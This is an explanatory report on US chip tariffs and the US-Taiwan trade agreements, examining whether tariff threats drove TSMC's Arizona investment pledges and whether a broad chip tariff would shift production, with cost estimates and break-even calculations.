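The United States has carried out parts of the memorandum, but not the part on chips. In May 2026 it capped its Section 232 duties on Taiwanese car parts and wood products at 15% and removed its metal tariffs from certain aircraft components, according to the Federal Register's *Implementing Certain Tariff-Related Elements of a Trade and Security Agreement* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *U.S. formalizes tariff concessions for Taiwan under investment MOU* (2026) reports that Riley Walters of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, took this as a sign that the United States was honouring the deal.

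That is some reason to expect the chip quotas to follow. The administration made the May changes under an executive order that lets Lutnick and Greer rewrite the tariff schedule to carry out trade deals, and they could add the chip quotas the same way, without a vote in Congress. For now, the quotas would have little effect. Commerce described them as relief from "future" Section 232 duties, so they do not appear to cover the phase-one tariff on AI chips bound for China. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review said Taiwan had won the "prospect" of preferential treatment.

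A second document, the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, followed on 12 February 2026. It deals mainly with Taiwan's barriers to American goods and the reciprocal tariffs. On chips, it notes the preferential treatment promised in January, according to the *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* from Greer's office, USTR. The agreement is not yet in force. Taiwanese law requires the cabinet to send it to the legislature, which the opposition controls, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet to seek cross-party support for U.S. trade pact, MOU* (2026). Cheng said the cabinet would submit the January memorandum with it, according to Liu, Pan Yuan and Lei's *Taiwan and U.S. sign pivotal trade agreement Feb. 13* (2026).

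Eight days after the signing, the Supreme Court struck down the reciprocal tariffs that the agreement was meant to reduce. In early March, Taiwan was waiting for Washington to explain how the ruling affected the deal, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan-U.S. trade deal still awaiting U.S. notification* (2026). On 26 November, Cheng said the cabinet would send the deal to the legislature once the two sides had finalised it, according to 三立新聞網's *美301報告出爐台灣獲15%稅率 鄭麗君：台美協議底定後將送國會審議*. 洪 (2026) reported in *美擬對台課15％產能過剩關稅 鄭麗君：有信心續享2232項產品豁免* that she expected the United States to settle its replacement tariffs on Taiwan in January 2027.

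The delay does not directly block the chip quotas, because the quotas come from the memorandum, which Washington began to implement without waiting for Taiwan's legislature. But if the legislature rejected the package, the administration could easily withhold the chip relief, which is not yet in the tariff schedule.

### Chips that other companies import

Even a generous quota would not cover all of TSMC's chips, because other companies often import them into the United States. Liu said in August 2025 that most chips made by Taiwanese companies go to assembly plants in Taiwan, so a tariff on chips alone would have a limited direct effect, according to Kao. When such a chip enters the country inside a server or a phone, the company that imports the finished product owes any duty.

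This will matter a great deal if Trump extends the phase-two tariff to products that contain chips. Cheng said in January that Taiwan's preferential treatment covers both chips and derivative products, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan 1st nation eligible for U.S. duty-free quotas* (2026). But Commerce offered the quota to Taiwanese companies that build chip capacity in the United States. Apple is not Taiwanese, and a Taiwanese company that assembles servers may have no fab there.

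Press reports in early 2026 described a plan to close this gap by letting TSMC pass its tariff relief on to its American customers. In one example, a company with a quota of 250,000 wafers that imported only 50,000 itself could let customers use the other 200,000. TSMC would gain a new advantage over rival foundries because its customers would save on tariffs, and it might also be able to choose which customers received the relief. Customs officers would need a way to trace TSMC's chips through other companies' products.

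The plan had not taken effect by early December 2026. Commerce left it out of the fact sheet on the January agreement, and Trump had not imposed the broad tariff that the customers would need relief from.

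## Did the tariff threat cause the investment, and would broad tariffs work?

The tariff threat probably helped bring about TSMC's $100 billion pledge of March 2025, but it does not explain most of the company's growth. Customers want more AI chips than TSMC can make, so it is also building rapidly in Taiwan, where a US tariff gives it no reason to build. A broad tariff of 25% would probably outweigh the extra cost of making chips in Arizona. But new fabs take years to build, so American buyers would pay the duty long before much production moved.

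### What TSMC has promised and what it has built

TSMC chose Arizona in 2020 with an initial commitment of $12 billion, according to Faisal (2026), in *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab*. It has raised the figure four times since:

| Date | Announced total | Increase | Planned facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | – | One fab |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | $28 billion | Two fabs |
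| April 2024 | $65 billion | $25 billion | Three fabs |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | $100 billion | Six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | $100 billion | Twelve fabs and packaging plants and a research centre |

TSMC pledged three-quarters of the total, $200 billion, during Trump's second term. But these are plans, and TSMC cannot have spent most of the money yet. It spent $167 billion on capital projects worldwide in the five years to the end of 2025, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and another $26.8 billion in the first half of 2026. Even if all of that had gone to Arizona, TSMC would still have been $71 billion short of its pledge, and it was also building in Taiwan, Japan and Germany.

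In early December 2026, only the first Phoenix fab was making chips in volume, as it had since the fourth quarter of 2024. According to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), the second was due to follow in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned. The other three were at earlier stages of construction.

The newest $100 billion has no firm timetable. Wei told investors in July that TSMC had a plan but that the schedule would depend on the market and customer demand (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). If demand for AI chips fell, TSMC could slow down without formally withdrawing the pledge.

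### The dispute over $365 billion

On 4 December 2026, at the groundbreaking for the fifth fab, Wei announced that TSMC was investing an additional $100 billion in Phoenix. Trump said this brought the total to $365 billion. Fox Business called the investment a surprise and described the $365 billion total as "potential" (Stimson, 2026, *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*).

TSMC corrected the figure the same day. According to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026), a spokesperson said Wei had already mentioned this $100 billion on the July earnings call. "TSMC's official investment in Arizona remains US$265 billion," the company wrote. When Reuters asked the White House about the difference, an official stood by $365 billion. EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026) reported that the White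 House used $365 billion again in a press release on 5 December.

TSMC's figure is more credible because TSMC is spending the money and its plan has not grown since July. The Commerce Department said in July that $265 billion would pay for 12 facilities, and Reuters reported the same number of facilities in December. The previous $100 billion added four plants, so another $100 billion should have added several more.

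The job figures differ too. Wei spoke of 40,000 construction jobs, 18,000 jobs at TSMC and 20,000 indirect jobs, or 78,000 altogether. The White House claimed more than 100,000 direct jobs.

Wei caused some of the confusion by describing money he had announced five months earlier as additional. TSMC may still increase its American investment. In October, Wei said the company had sent a team to assess sites outside Arizona, including Texas, but he had not committed to building there.

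### Tariffs, subsidies or customers?

The timing of the March 2025 pledge fits Trump's explanation. In late January he had threatened Taiwanese chips with tariffs of up to 100%. Five weeks later, Wei promised at the White House to spend two and a half times as much in Arizona as TSMC had planned. A company facing such a threat has good reason to make a large promise early and to let the president take part in the announcement. But TSMC might have expanded further in Arizona without the threat, and the threat cannot explain the $65 billion that TSMC had already promised.

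The July 2026 pledge is harder to credit to tariffs. By then Trump had been threatening a broad chip tariff for well over a year without imposing one, and the deadline for trade negotiations had passed three days before the pledge with no announcement. The Commerce Department attributed the pledge to the January agreement with Taiwan, but without a phase-two tariff in place, the agreement's duty-free quotas offered at most protection against a future one.

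Wei instead credited the AI market, which he said was so strong "that we announce additional USD100 billion investment in Arizona", and he thanked American customers and federal, state and city governments for their support. He did not mention tariffs during the July call, and in January he had mentioned them only as a risk to demand, especially for consumer products. His silence is weak evidence that tariffs played no part, because TSMC's chief executive would gain little by telling shareholders or the Taiwanese public that he was building abroad under pressure.

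TSMC's spending elsewhere is better evidence, and it suggests that demand is driving the expansion. On the day of the July pledge, the company raised its worldwide capital budget for 2026 from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. It expected revenue to grow by more than 40% that year. Morningstar attributed the larger budget to cloud companies raising their own budgets for 2027. Wei said that TSMC was building 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years. In October he put the number overseas at five or six. If tariffs were the main reason for the expansion, TSMC would have little reason to build more than twice as many plants in Taiwan, where its exports would face them, as overseas.

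Demand also explains why TSMC sped up work in Phoenix. In July 2025 the company brought forward its second and third fabs "by several quarters" to meet orders from companies such as Apple and Nvidia, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Silicon supplier TSMC to speed up construction of American chip plants* (2025). In January 2026 Wei said that his AI customers were asking for a lot of support from the American fab, and that TSMC had bought a second large piece of land nearby.

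But demand for chips does not explain why TSMC should make them in Arizona, where its costs are higher. Wei told investors in January that all overseas decisions depended on customers' needs, "as they value some geographic flexibility", and on "a necessary level of government support". Customers might value that flexibility because they fear a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, or because they fear American tariffs, which many of them would have to pay as importers. If tariffs were a reason, Trump's threat would have influenced TSMC through its customers, and Wei could truthfully say he was following their wishes.

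Government support is the other condition Wei named. The CHIPS Act grant cannot explain the recent expansion, because it stayed at $6.6 billion while TSMC's plans grew by $200 billion. The 35% tax credit is a more plausible explanation because it grows with spending, so $10 billion of qualifying costs earns a $3.5 billion credit. TSMC also broke ground on its fifth fab four weeks before the end of 2026, the credit's deadline for starting construction.

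The deadline gave TSMC a large financial reason to start the fifth fab in 2026 rather than 2027. But the timing may be a coincidence, and a ceremony alone does not prove that construction has begun for tax purposes. The credit is a much weaker explanation for the plants that TSMC will start later, unless the company expects Congress to extend it.

Demand therefore best explains how much TSMC is building in total. Tariffs, subsidies and customers' worries about Taiwan all affect how much of it goes to Arizona, but the public evidence cannot separate their effects. Tariff threats and AI demand both grew in 2025, so nobody can observe what TSMC would have done with only one of them. Trump's claim that the threat alone brought the investment goes well beyond this evidence.

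### The case for a broad tariff

Even if past threats prompted less investment than Trump says, an actual tariff might prompt more. The administration's argument starts with national security. When Apple or Nvidia chooses where to have its chips made, it considers its own costs and risks, but it has less reason to consider what would happen to hospitals, car factories and the armed forces if a war cut off supplies from Taiwan. A tariff would give these companies a reason to prefer American-made chips, without the public cost of a grant.

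The argument depends on how much more it costs to make chips in Arizona. Estimates vary widely:

- TechInsights, a company that analyses chips and how they are made, estimated in 2025 that processing a wafer in Arizona cost TSMC less than 10% more than in Taiwan. Most of a wafer's cost comes from the machines, which cost much the same everywhere.
- Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in July 2025 that chips from the Arizona fab would cost her company more than 5% but less than 20% more.
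- Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, said in 2022 that making chips in the United States cost about 50% more than in Taiwan. He was drawing on TSMC's experience with an older American plant, not the Phoenix fabs.

Su was talking about the price a customer pays, so a duty of between 5% and 20% would cancel the difference. The other two figures concern the cost of production, which is only part of the price. Customs officers normally charge duty on the price, so a lower rate is enough:

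Break-even duty = extra cost of producing in Arizona × production cost as a share of the price

TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026. Production therefore cost about 32% of the price. If producing in Arizona adds 50% to that cost, the break-even duty is 50% × 32%, or about 16%.

| Estimate | Extra cost in Arizona | Break-even duty |
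|---|---|---|
| TechInsights | Less than 10% of production cost | Less than about 3% |
| Su | 5–20% of the customer's price | 5–20% |
| Chang | About 50% of production cost | About 16% |

These results are rough because the margin is a company-wide average and new fabs have unusually high costs while they increase production. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and by three to four points later. On revenue of about $176 billion, roughly the company's 2026 forecast, two to three points would be $3.5–5.3 billion a year. That includes Japan and Germany as well as Arizona, but it shows that building abroad is a substantial recurring expense, which a one-time grant of $6.6 billion would not cover for long.

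On all three estimates, a 25% duty would make an Arizona chip cheaper for an American buyer than an imported one. A 100% or 300% duty would only widen the price gap. The 15% duty that Taiwan says it negotiated for imports above the quota might not be enough, since it falls within Su's range and just below the figure derived from Chang's estimate. Imports within the quota are duty-free, so the tariff would give TSMC no reason to make those chips in Arizona. The quota does reward TSMC for building capacity there, whichever chips it imports.

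### Why production would move slowly

TSMC can respond to a tariff only if it has somewhere else to make the chips. Wei said in January 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build, and that the company's record spending that year would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. If Trump imposed a broad tariff in January 2027, a fab that TSMC began in response would probably not produce much before 2029 or 2030. Trump leaves office in January 2029, and a company deciding on a plant that will run for decades has to allow for the possibility that his successor could remove the tariff.

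TSMC also makes its newest chips in Taiwan first. Wei said in April that this is because a new process needs close cooperation between the factory and the research teams (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). A buyer who needs chips made with the latest process would have to import them whatever the tariff rate. Once TSMC completes its earlier $165 billion plan, it expects about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips to be in Arizona.

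A tariff announced years ahead would reduce this problem, because companies could build before they had to pay. Trump suggested something similar in November when he spoke of a 200% tariff in two years. But a delayed tariff works only if companies believe it will take effect, and he has repeatedly missed his own deadlines.

### The objections and the replies

The most immediate objection to broad tariffs is their cost. A 25% duty on the $143.2 billion of computer processing units that the United States imported in the first half of 2026 would have come to $35.8 billion, or about $72 billion a year at the same pace. That is an upper limit, because companies would import less or find exemptions, but the cost depends heavily on whether Trump keeps exempting data centres.

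The wider economy could lose more than the amount of the duty. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, estimated in 2025 that a lasting 25% tariff on all imported chips would slow US economic growth by about 0.2% in the first year and 0.8% by the tenth. It reasoned that higher chip prices would lead companies to buy less computing equipment, making their workers less productive. The estimate assumes a blanket tariff, so it overstates the effect of one with quotas and exemptions for companies that build in the United States.

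Supporters can reply that the largest buyers can afford to pay. Wei checked the cloud companies' finances before raising TSMC's spending and concluded that "they are very rich". But if those companies paid the duty and kept importing, the tariff would raise money without moving much production. Buyers of phones and cheaper computers are more sensitive to price, and Wei said in July that rising component prices were already hurting that market. TSMC could absorb part of a duty from its high profits, but it has little reason to while customers want more chips than it can supply.

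A tariff could also make American fabs more expensive, as TSMC warned in its letter to Commerce. If TSMC imports a $1 billion machine, the 35% tax credit reduces its cost to $650 million. A 25% duty would raise that cost to $812.5 million, even if the credit also applied to the duty, so the government would take back almost half of its subsidy. TSMC could not avoid the duty by buying American versions of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers, because only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Trump could solve this by exempting machines for use in US fabs. That would be simpler than exempting chips, because large machines are much easier for customs officers to trace.

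Other governments might retaliate against American exports. China has shown that it can retaliate effectively. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced the reciprocal tariffs, it restricted exports of several rare earths, which manufacturers use in magnets and electronics. Allies have been more cautious. Taiwan responded to the threat of chip tariffs by negotiating and promising investment, partly because it relies on the United States for its defence. Retaliation is therefore a stronger objection to a tariff that hits China than to one that hits only Taiwan.

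Many Taiwanese have a different fear, that TSMC's move abroad will weaken the "silicon shield". This is the idea that the United States would defend Taiwan, and China would hesitate to attack it, because both need its chips. If Arizona could supply America, the United States might have less reason to risk defending Taiwan. Wei answers that TSMC will keep investing in Taiwan. The company's 13 planned plants there support his claim, as does the economics ministry's forecast that the island will keep about 80% of advanced production. But these figures should worry Lutnick, because the United States would still depend on Taiwanese fabs for a large part of its advanced chips.
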